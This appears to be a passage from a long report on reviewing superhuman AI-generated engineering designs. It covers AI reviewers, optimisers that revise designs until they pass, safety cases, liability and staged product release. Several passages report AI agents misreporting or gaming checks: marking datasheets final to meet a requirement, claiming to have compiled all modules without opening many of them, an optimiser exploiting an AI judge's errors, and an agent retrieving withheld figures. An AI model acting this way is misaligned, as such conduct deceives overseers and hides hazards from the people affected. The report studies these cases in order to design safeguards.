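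Some of the planted hazards should lie outside the reviewers' knowledge. A toxicologist could specify a coating that releases a harmful vapour few engineers have heard of, and see whether the reviewers ask for a test or consult a specialist. This is probably the closest available substitute for a hazard that nobody knows about, though it is easier to find because a reviewer who asks the right person will get an answer.

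## Automated reviewers and designs revised until they pass

A company whose reviewers miss too many planted hazards may want to add AI reviewers, which can read a design in minutes and apply some microbiology as well as engineering. They could supply the knowledge about people that a human-blind design system lacks. But an AI reviewer is cheap enough to use hundreds of times on one design, and if a company keeps revising a design until it passes, the final version may contain hazards that the reviewer cannot detect.

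### A wind-turbine foundation approved in principle

A system called The AI Engineer designed the floating foundation that uses 8.1% less steel than its human-designed counterpart. Yu and colleagues could not send every candidate to a certification body, so they used an automated reviewer to decide when to stop searching. This reviewer is a set of formulas, not a language model. It takes two to five minutes to grade a candidate from 0 to 100 on each of five criteria, and steel and cost make up 55% of the overall score. The search can end only when a candidate scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on every criterion.

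Yu and colleagues calibrated the formulas on 11 existing floating wind projects. They also scored the same projects against published certification rules. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 11 projects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

They submitted the best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the basic design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about moorings and extreme weather. After some refinements to the design, the society granted *approval in principle*, which means that the concept meets the relevant rules and is ready for detailed design. The approval does not cover the detailed design, fabrication or installation.

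Yu and colleagues treat the approval as proof that their threshold predicts regulators' judgement, but one approved design is weak evidence. Even if only 5% of designs that scored above 85 could win approval, a single submission would have a one in 20 chance of succeeding. The team submitted no low-scoring design, so nobody knows whether the society would have rejected one. The approval is also weak evidence that the automated reviewer can find hazards to workers, since none of its five grades covers them.

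### A chemical plant reviewed by the model that designed it

In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) tested AI reviewers on the design of a whole chemical plant. AI agents turned a written brief into a preliminary design for a plant that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day, including piping drawings, a layout and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The design sessions cost $224 in model charges. Claude Opus 5.5 both designed and reviewed the plant, in separate sessions, and no independent engineer has checked the result.

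The AI reviewers were useful. In 26 sessions they recorded 93 problems and sent work back 13 times. For example, they noticed that the designers had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure on equipment that runs at about 150 times that pressure. They also caught an agent that had marked datasheets as final to make them count towards a requirement. But these findings show what the model catches in its own work, as Schweidtmann points out, and an engineer might catch other things.

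A separate program checked the files against fixed rules. Schweidtmann planted 19 faults with the rules in mind, and the program caught them all. An agent that could not see the rules then planted 12 more, and the program identified only 4. The program reported nothing when the agent changed a valve to fail open. When the agent chose plain carbon steel, which can turn brittle in the cold, for a drum at −33°C, the program reported only that a file had changed.

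Finally, Schweidtmann had an agent raise the plant's capacity by 20%. The agent updated 128 of the 161 files that another agent had predicted the change would affect, and the program found no errors. But the pipes and vessels were still sized for the smaller plant. With 20% more flow, the fluid in a pipe moves 20% faster and loses about 44% more pressure (1.2² = 1.44). The agent calculated that the fluid in 36 pipes now exceeded its design speed, and said so in its report. The program did not flag this because no rule compares a flow with the size of its pipe. A manager who looked only at the error count would have thought the new design was complete.

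Automatic checks on AI-built factory simulations also missed errors in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026). They flagged 16 of 30 silent errors, but could not detect when an agent had misread the specification, because the resulting model was internally consistent.

### How well language models find hazards

Early results were poor. Siddique cites a study in which 64% of a language model's hazard-analysis responses contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios were valid. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow rather than changes to the design.

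Newer models write convincing hazard descriptions but still rate risks badly. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on real analyses from the car industry. In every case, a car produced drive force when it should not have. Engineers rate how often the situation arises, how badly someone could be hurt and how easily the driver could avoid the harm, and a table converts the three ratings into a risk class.

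The models usually identified who was in danger but often left out circumstances that matter, such as a slope or a slippery road. At assigning risk classes, the best model scored 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally, while a few simple rules scored 0.171. The models put 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the class that needs none. That share rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

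The models had particular trouble judging whether a driver could avoid the accident. That is a serious weakness in a reviewer meant mainly to supply knowledge about people. However, stronger models have come out since, and the test covers only one kind of malfunction.

The information a company gives an AI reviewer can matter as much as the choice of model. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 software designs. Some violated requirements that appeared only in a conversation between the developer and the drafting agent. An AI reviewer that had the conversation caught these violations in 416 of 423 checks, and one that had only the design document caught them in 1 of 423. The second result was expected, because Farrag had chosen violations that the document alone would not reveal. But a reviewer that receives only the ventilator's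 drawings and heat-recovery targets lacks information in much the same way if nobody mentions that the ventilator will run in humid climates.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created each of the other seven by deleting something from a paper.

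Litvak's result is a good reason to use several models. A second reviewer built on the same model adds less. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reported that the findings of two such reviewers overlapped by 52%, compared with 37% to 46% for reviewers built on different models. Even different models often make the same mistakes, as the AI-written versions of the missile-defence program did.

Software can also force a model to be systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every control action and each of the four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, but a controller missing from the diagram gets no entries. When the researchers ran the tool on itself, a strong pair of models recovered 26 of its 29 safety principles and a weaker pair recovered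 15, so better models may well find more hazards too.

People still have to check the output. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, produced about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At two minutes a row, an engineer would need almost seven hours to check them. The engineer should also check how much the AI reviewer read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program without mentioning that it had never opened 85 of them.

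### Replacing a rejected design or revising it

Suppose that 10% of a system's designs have a hazard that reviewers can see, and another 1% have only a hidden hazard. Reviewers reject every design in the first group and none in the second. If the company throws rejected designs away and draws new ones, the hazardous share of accepted designs is

0.01 / (1 − 0.10) = 1.1%,

however many times it draws. Now suppose that the company revises each rejected design until it passes, and that half of the revisions remove the hazard while the other half only hide it. The hazardous share is then

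0.01 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 6%.

Out of 1,000 accepted designs, 60 are hazardous instead of 11, and the reviewers cannot tell the difference.

A fresh replacement has a 1.1% chance of containing a hidden hazard, so revising is safer only if fewer than 1.1% of revisions hide the hazard instead of removing it. An engineer who understands the fault may achieve this, but an optimiser probably won't. For example, an AI reviewer might check for puddles in cross-sections taken every 5 millimetres through the tangled ventilator core. The optimiser can pass this check by draining a damp pocket or by moving it between two cross-sections, and it will move the pocket if that reduces heat recovery less than draining it would.

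An inconsistent reviewer can also approve a hazardous design if a company keeps resubmitting it. If the reviewer catches the hazard 90% of the time, independently at each review, a company that submits the same design five times has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting it approved at least once.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system that caps submissions at five. Its checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The researchers also tried eight models as the reviewer. Each caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 changes without a planted defect. Each wrong rejection uses up one of the five submissions, so a company with a strict reviewer will be tempted to raise the cap.

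Scores from an AI reviewer can also rise without a matching improvement in the work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a score from an AI judge climbed from 23.1% to 80.0%, and on the scoreboard this looked the same as a real improvement. The optimiser had concentrated on cases where the judge was wrong, because points were easiest to gain there. Four rounds of refining the judge's instructions made no progress, and the only change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score.

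### What verdicts pass back to the designer

A company that uses a reviewer's verdicts to guide the search loses some of the independence that makes a human-blind system easier to audit. The system still has no information about lungs, but after a thousand verdicts its designs reflect what looks safe to the reviewer. But without any feedback, the system will keep producing damp cores that the company has to pay to reject.

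It is better to give the optimiser the reviewer's knowledge as a measurable requirement, such as the limit on retained water, than as a verdict. The retained water can then be weighed, so the optimiser gains nothing from the reviewer's blind spots, though it could still exploit a gap in the requirement.

Where the company does use verdicts, it can limit how much each one reveals. Suppose it allows five submissions and the reviewer answers only yes or no. If the system always responds to a rejection in the same way, there is only one possible fifth design, so the verdicts can determine only which of five designs is accepted, if any. If the reviewer instead gives a score from 0 to 100, the fifth design can depend on four scores, which allows about 104 million possibilities (101⁴), and written comments allow far more.

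Withholding a reviewer's comments may hinder revision less than expected. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), AI agents revised draft patents over four rounds. An AI judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the agents saw its comments, and to 6.33 when they did not. The agents therefore achieved about 70% of the gain without the comments, though the judge's scores may not match a patent attorney's assessment.

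### A final check kept out of the search

The company should also keep at least one check that plays no part in the search, preferably one that uses a different method. For the ventilator, this could be the six-month spore test. Suppose this final check catches half of the hidden hazards and the company discards every design that fails. If the company revised its rejected designs earlier, the final check lowers the hazardous share from 6% to 3.1%, still almost three times the share for fresh draws without a final check. The check would have to catch about 82% of the hidden hazards to match that share. With both fresh draws and the final check, the hazardous share is 0.6%.

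Discarding a core after a six-month test is expensive, so the company will want to adjust the core and retest it. But once the company uses the result to revise the core, the spore test has become part of the search, and the company needs a new final check. It could at least repeat the test in a climate it has not used before.

Keeping a check secret from an AI agent is difficult. Schweidtmann withheld published figures for the energy use of ammonia plants from the design agents, to compare the finished design with them later. During the work, one agent searched the internet and downloaded a document containing some of the figures. No design value appears to have moved towards them, but Schweidtmann could not rule out some influence. Secrecy matters less when the check measures the harm itself, because releasing no spores in a long, realistic test is a good result for a core even if the designer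 knew about the test.

Whoever runs the final check also needs to know how many designs the company tried and what feedback it used. The AI Engineer logs every step of its work, which let Yu and colleagues trace each of the certification society's questions to the relevant calculation. A similar log could list every rejected version of the ventilator core and the reviewer's response to each.

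## Who approves a design and who answers for it

Even with a complete log of rejected versions, test results and reviewers' comments, someone has to decide whether the ventilator may go on sale. In British nuclear power, rail and defence, similar decisions are usually based on a *safety case*, a documented argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

### From evidence to a decision

A safety case starts from a *claim*, a statement that may be true or false, such as "the core dries within a day". The *evidence* is a test result or other observation, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims are supported by smaller ones, so the case forms a tree.

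In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask the people who build a safety case to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt it. Some defeaters undercut the evidence. For example, if the laboratory weighed the cores after a run in dry air, the weights are weak evidence about humid nights. Others contradict the claim directly, such as the discovery of mould spores in the air leaving the core.

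They also recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

(P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)) / (P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)).

Suppose 95% of cores that dry properly pass the weighing test, and 5% of damp ones do. A pass then has a weight of (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 as evidence of dryness. If dry and damp cores are equally likely to recover enough heat, a good heat-recovery result has a weight of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to numbers here, but either way it is useful to ask whether a result is more likely from a dry core than a damp one.

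Each step of the argument should also follow logically where possible. Reviewers who have ruled out every hazard on their list can conclude that the core is harmless only if the list is complete. The claim that the list is complete therefore needs its own evidence, and for a superhuman design it is probably the weakest claim in the case.

### A safety case for the ventilator

An honest case for the tangled core might make a modest main claim: in three tested climates, the core leaves the air as fit to breathe as a flat-plate core does. The supporting claims, with invented results, could look like this:

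| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Position at approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core dries after a humid night | All 40 cores weighed, some tilted or dusty, held under 5 grams of water after an hour | A wet core after a longer or hotter run | Accepted, though up to 7.5% of cores could still fail |
| Mould does not grow in it | 12 cores released no extra spores in six months | Extra spores, or mould that starts later | Weakly supported for six months, open after that |
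| Its materials last | Chemists' advice, and cores cut open after accelerated ageing | Flaking or cracks in real homes | Open after the fifth year |
| Reviewers have listed every serious hazard | Two teams made separate lists | A hazard that neither team knew about | Open |

The case should also state that nobody knows which passages carry water or why the core recovers so much heat, and that any change to the core therefore requires repeating the tests.

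*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that when assessors cannot remove a doubt, they may record it as a residual risk, which someone must accept before the system goes into use. It also points out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how much evidence is enough. The approver has to choose one, and it should be higher for a bedroom ventilator than for a detector in a closed laboratory.

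### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

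According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 2% chance of such a fire each year would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without one (0.98³⁰). By the measure above, the clean record would then have a weight of only about 0.3.

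Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the Nimrod safety case did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft took no part in preparing it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. He found that writers of military safety cases generally argued that equipment was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. He proposed renaming the documents "Risk Cases", making them much shorter and giving operators a major role in writing them.

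Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, objects to them partly because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore oil regime, defends them in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that the Nimrod case was a seriously flawed example and that a strong regulator counters the bias by challenging each case. He also objects that Leveson gave no source for her statement that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

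Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write them only at the end of development. But they find the worry about confirmation bias credible, and they concede that there is little good evidence that safety cases improve safety. Good evidence is also lacking for most other safety methods, because their effects are so hard to measure. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

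A new ventilator core has no 30-year record to reassure its reviewers, but its excellent heat recovery could reassure them in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that someone also write a *countercase*, which argues that the main claim is false, and this remedy seems well suited to the problem. The manufacturer could give the job to a separate team and pay it for the objections that survive scrutiny.

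### Admitting AI-made work one piece at a time

A safety case covers a whole product, but engineers also have to decide which pieces of AI-made work to accept along the way. In October 2026, Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast proposed a formal procedure for this. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides a project into small units of work and assigns each one to one of five types:

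| Type | What the AI does | How the unit's result is accepted or produced |
|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the result | A fixed program checks it against an approved specification |
| B | Produces the result | A statistical test, calibrated on many similar results, accepts it |
| C | Drafts or advises | A named, authorised person accepts the draft or makes the decision |
| D | Nothing | Established software produces it |
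| E | Nothing | Usually, people produce it |

Before work begins, each unit needs a written record of the requirement in ordinary language, any version of it that a computer can check, the type, the acceptance method and what that method guarantees. The record also lists the evidence that the method works and, where one applies, a *fallback* for results that fail. If any required evidence is missing, the AI may not take part in that unit and the existing process continues.

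A refused result goes no further. Depending on the fallback, the AI tries again, an engineer does the work, or an authorised person decides what to do. If the fallback also fails, the unit has no result to pass on.

Tan tried the procedure on part of an aircraft wing, a project of 17 units. In the only Type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's geometry. Its first attempt passed all 23 checks. If the checker had refused three attempts, an engineer would have written the program, subject to the same checks. If the engineer's version had also failed, work on the unit would have stopped.

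The more informative refusal came later, from established software. The calculated stress in one part of the wing was 246.5 megapascals, about half the permitted 469. But the previous, coarser calculation had given 182.6, and Tan had required in advance that the results agree to within 5%. The software therefore withheld a pass and left the decision to human judgement. The rules allowed for unreliable stresses where the wing was clamped, but not at the other end, where they appeared. Tan recorded the omission and did not change the rule to obtain a pass. This was good discipline, but Tan also made the human judgements, so the trial was not an independent review.

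The procedure cannot guarantee that a specification captures what people need, as with a ventilator core that meets the limit on retained water and still grows mould. Tan derives a formula for how much this matters in recurring work. Let a be the share of AI-made results that the checker accepts. Among those cases, let m be the share in which the old process would have produced a bad result, and g the share in which the AI's result passes the check but is bad anyway. If the checker makes no mistakes and the fallback works as well as the old process did, then

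change in the share of good results = a × (m − g).

Suppose a perfect checker accepts 80% of cores, human designers would have made mistakes in 5% of those cores, and 8% of the accepted AI designs have a hazard that the specification omits. The share of sound designs then changes by 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.08) = −2.4 percentage points, so the products are worse even though the checker made no errors.

### What an engineer's signature means

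For Type C units, Tan guarantees only that an authorised person made the decision, not that it was right. Professional rules require more. In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed engineer to sign and seal plans for structures such as buildings and bridges. The seal means the engineer was in *responsible charge*, which requires real control over the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans outside their competence or plans that others prepared without their direction and control.

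A licensing board can punish an engineer who signs without checking, as Missouri's did after the Hyatt Regency collapse. Injured people can also sue for negligence. Courts usually ask whether the defendant used the care and skill of a reasonably competent engineer, so an honest mistake is not always negligence.

These rules may not apply to the ventilator, because many American states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing. In the European Union, the manufacturer of many kinds of product signs a declaration that the product meets the legal requirements and takes responsibility for it.

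Whether anyone can honestly sign for a design they can't explain depends on what they assert by signing. Engineers have always relied on things they don't fully understand, including software whose code they have never read. An engineer could truthfully sign that the ventilator core passed specified tests and that its heat transfer remains unexplained, but not that it has no other hazards. For a flight-control part, even that limited statement would be inadequate, because tests can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

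Control is a harder condition to meet. An engineer can reasonably claim to have directed the work if they wrote the objectives, chose the design space and could reject the result, but not if they received a finished core on Friday and had to sign by Monday. Several specialists could each sign for the hazards they know, but someone would still have to sign that the list of hazards is complete.

Engineers in regulated industries already face a milder version of this problem. Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten practitioners from fields including aerospace, cars and medical devices. Nine reported that AI tools had given them outputs the tools could not explain. One tool omitted a link between a car's brakes and its central controller without flagging the omission. Some engineers traced every element of a diagram back to a written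 requirement by hand, and one two-week design phase stretched to almost six. Another engineer's team kept the outputs internal because it could not explain them.

The sample was small, the researchers recruited it through LinkedIn, and the tools were weaker than current ones. The tools also produced software diagrams, not physical designs. Superhuman designs are harder to check, because an engineer can compare a diagram with the sentence it came from, but no sentence in the ventilator's specification corresponds to a particular channel.

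### Liability for a hazard nobody could have known

If the ventilator makes a family ill, their claim for compensation need not depend on who signed. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if the manufacturers were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software and digital manufacturing files count as products, so a company that sold the file for printing the core could be liable too.

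The new rules cover products that enter the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older products. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws.

The family must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect, the link or both excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume what the family cannot prove, provided the family shows that it is at least likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption, but this could be hard for an unexplained core.

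A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone, not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect. This defence would almost certainly fail for mould in a damp ventilator, because weighing the ventilator could have revealed the water. A company that made cooling systems before *Legionella* was discovered would have had a much better argument. Being unable to explain a design is therefore not a defence in itself, and neither is a regulator's approval.

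Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg had removed it for all products, and Spain for food and medicines. States may also pass new laws removing it for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. The defence leaves injured people to bear their own losses from unknowable hazards. Removing it shifts those losses to manufacturers, which may discourage useful new products.

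The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product entered the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability to injured people by contract, so a warning that nobody understands the core would not count as a waiver. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the unresolved doubts in its safety case. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write down fewer doubts, although hiding evidence from the court would create a presumption that the product was defective.

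American product liability is mostly state law. An influential legal summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative left the product not reasonably safe. A family could point to the flat-plate core as the alternative, but would probably lose in most states if nobody could have foreseen the hazard. One exception came in 1982, when New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been unknowable. The court limited that ruling two years later.

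### Whether to hold the signatory responsible

The case for holding a named person responsible is that otherwise everyone can assume someone else checked, as happened with the connection at the Hyatt Regency. The Nimrod Review named individuals as well as organisations. Someone whose career depends on what they sign also has a reason to refuse, and can cite a professional duty if a manager objects.

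The opposing view is that a signature can shift blame onto someone who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who approves twice as many designs as before, without time to test any of them, is in this position. Punishing that reviewer would leave the workload unchanged and might lead the next one to record less. The flight-simulator experiments with pilots also give little reason to expect accountability alone to make people more careful.

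The second view seems stronger for designs that nobody understands, unless the company gives the signatory real power. The signatory would need enough time and money to order tests, access to the log of rejected versions, and the right to stop a release without a manager's consent. A company could demonstrate this power by publishing how often its signatories refuse to sign. If they have approved all of the last 500 designs, including the ones with planted hazards, their signatures are weak evidence that a design is safe.

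## Releasing a product in stages and watching it afterwards

A signatory's right to stop a release is of little use once the manufacturer has shipped a hundred thousand ventilators. In a *staged release*, the manufacturer supplies a product to successively larger groups of users and decides after each group whether to continue. *Post-market surveillance* means collecting and analyzing reports of harm once a product is on sale. Both can reveal hazards that every earlier check missed, but only after people have been exposed to them.

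### How much a stage can detect

If a product harms a share p of its users, the chance that at least one of n users comes to harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a product that harms 1 user in 10,000, this gives:

| Users in the stage | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Like the rule of three, these figures assume that a single case would reveal the hazard. For a common complaint such as a cough, the manufacturer needs a comparison group, as in a drug trial. The number of people needed in each group is about

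n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the usual rate of the illness and p₂ is the rate among users. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This is where the figure of 163,000 comes from for a drug that raises the rate of heart attacks from 1.0% to 1.1%. Such a drug harms 1 user in 1,000, ten times as many as the product in the table, yet detecting the harm takes 326,000 people instead of 30,000. Larger effects are much easier to find, because the formula squares the difference. A rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 people in each group.

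The longer a harm takes to appear, the more people are put at risk. If a manufacturer sells 200,000 ventilators a year and the harm takes five years to appear, a million units will be in use when the first buyers fall ill. If the ventilator harms 1 household in 1,000, about a thousand households will eventually be affected, unless removing the core in time prevents the illness. Selling fewer units in the first stage would reduce that number, but it would not make the harm appear sooner.

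### Rules for the ventilator

A manufacturer can choose the size of each stage by estimating how many people it might harm. After a stage of m users, none of whom was harmed, the rule of three puts the true rate of harm below about 3/m, so a next stage of n users could harm up to about 3n/m people. This limit depends only on the ratio between the two stages. A stage ten times as large as the last could harm up to about 30 people, and one three times as large up to about 9. Smaller steps take longer. If each step lasts two years, going from 300 homes to 300,000 takes 6 years in three tenfold steps or 14 years in seven threefold steps.

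An invented plan for the tangled core might use tenfold steps:

| Homes | Wait before the next stage | What the manufacturer checks | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 year, including a humid summer | Spores and retained water, every month | Any core repeatedly releases more spores than it takes in |
| 3,000, plus 3,000 with flat-plate cores | 2 years | Coughs, sleep and headaches; the inside of 50 used cores | Coughs exceed an agreed margin, or a material crumbles |
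| 30,000 | 3 years | Complaints, repair records and a sample of spore counts | Doctors attribute a serious illness to the core |

If 1% of cores grow mould within a year, the first stage has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The questionnaire in the second stage is much less sensitive. If 10% of households would report a lasting cough anyway, 3,000 homes in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 12.3%. The questionnaire would probably miss a rise to 11%, which is 1,000 extra households with a cough among 100,000. Spore counts are more useful because the air leaving each core can be compared with the air entering it.

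The wait should be longer than the harm takes to develop, or at least longer than its early signs take to appear. The manufacturer can also keep checking the first homes during the later stages. The oldest 300 cores will have run for six years when general sales begin. But if a slow hazard affects only 1 core in 1,000, there is a 26% chance that at least one of those 300 has it.

As on a building site, the manufacturer should fix the stopping rules in advance, and it should also decide how often to check the results. If it checks accumulating data five times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Medical researchers usually require stronger evidence at the early checks to deal with this. For a ventilator, it may be better to tolerate more false alarms, because an unnecessary pause loses a few months of sales, while a missed warning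 harms people's health.

Stopping a release helps existing users only if the manufacturer can find them and replace their cores. The manufacturer therefore needs an address for every core, and should release no more cores in a stage than it can recall in a reasonable time. If its technicians can replace 500 cores a week, recalling 30,000 takes more than a year. The homes in early stages should also resemble those of later customers. Enthusiasts who volunteer early are likely to clean their filters, so their homes may not reveal problems caused by dirty ones.

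### Products that cannot be staged

Staging works only if the manufacturer controls how many people the product reaches and can end their exposure. A large bridge meets neither condition, since everyone who crosses depends on the same structure from the first day. A builder could first try the same design method on a footbridge over an empty field and wait several years. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't reveal the kinds of failure that occur only in long bridges.

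A long-lasting chemical stays in the environment after sales end. Suppose 10 tonnes of the ventilator's coating escape each year, and half of what has escaped breaks down every 30 years. If a regulator bans the coating after five years, about 47 tonnes will remain, and about 24 tonnes will still be there 30 years later. The chemical will also have reached people who never bought a ventilator, so researchers may struggle to find an unexposed group for comparison.

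Products that reproduce are even harder to control. If a company releases 1,000 microbes designed to digest plastic and their number doubles every week, there will be about a billion after 20 weeks. Growth would slow eventually, but the company could not control when. It can hold trials in sealed tanks, but those are tests before release, not a stage of it. Regulators should demand much stronger evidence before the first release of these products than they would for a ventilator, and refuse permission if nobody can provide it.

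### Early users as test subjects

The ethical objection to staged release is that it turns the first customers into test subjects, who take on a risk so that later customers don't have to. In a drug trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan and participants give informed consent, but a shop can sell someone a ventilator without either.

The usual reply is that a full release exposes more people. It is also an experiment, but with far more subjects and worse records. Suppose the core makes somebody ill in 1% of homes after two years. If 200,000 cores were sold each year, 400,000 homes would have one when the illness first appeared, and 4,000 of them could be affected. In a first stage of 300 homes, the illness would affect about three.

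This reply is a convincing argument against immediate full release, but it does not show that the first 300 households should take the risk, because the manufacturer could keep selling flat-plate cores. Keeping the old design is harder to justify when the new one is a stent that would save lives.

If the manufacturer goes ahead, it owes early users more than an ordinary sale requires. It should tell them that nobody can fully explain the core, remove it for free on request, and pay for any harm without making them prove negligence. A large discount is a poor way to recruit them because it would shift the risk towards poorer households. Children can't consent, and tenants may have no say in what their landlord installs. Yet a stage without babies or people with asthma would reveal little about the people most at risk. A reasonable compromise is to begin with healthy adults who own their homes,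 and to include others if a year of spore counts shows no problem.

### Voluntary reports and how to read them

After a product goes on general sale, regulators depend heavily on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harm. These reports cost little to collect, can cover every user, and can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. But most cases are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

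People often fail to report even severe harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. Only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme. Reporting is also low for medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or a fault involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one, though results varied widely between surveys.

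Under-reporting makes a large release much less likely to reveal a rare harm. A product that harms 1 in 10,000 users should harm about three people in a release to 30,000. If people report 6% of cases, the regulator has only a 16% chance of receiving at least one report. Raising that chance to 95% would take 500,000 users.

Regulators also often don't know how many people use a product, so they cannot turn reports into a rate. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* notes this limitation of MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports. *Disproportionality statistics* partly avoid the problem by asking whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Here is an invented example:

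| | Breathing complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled core | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| All other ventilators | 480 | 11,520 | 12,000 |

Breathing complaints make up 24 / 200 = 12% of reports about the tangled core and 480 / 12,000 = 4% of reports about the others. The *proportional reporting ratio* is 12 / 4 = 3. Analysts commonly investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

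The ratio is a reason to investigate, not an estimate of risk. A newspaper story about mould could double the number of breathing complaints without anyone else falling ill. Complaints about an unrelated fault could also hide a real problem. If the tangled core whistled and 400 people complained about the noise, breathing complaints would fall to 24 / 600 = 4% of all reports about the core, and the ratio would drop to 1.

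### Rofecoxib

Voluntary reports are particularly poor at revealing a rise in an illness that is already common. More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, between May 1999 and September 2004. It increased the risk of heart attacks, but many users were elderly, so a heart attack would not have surprised their doctors. Suppose 1% of such patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see, on average, one extra heart attack every four years.

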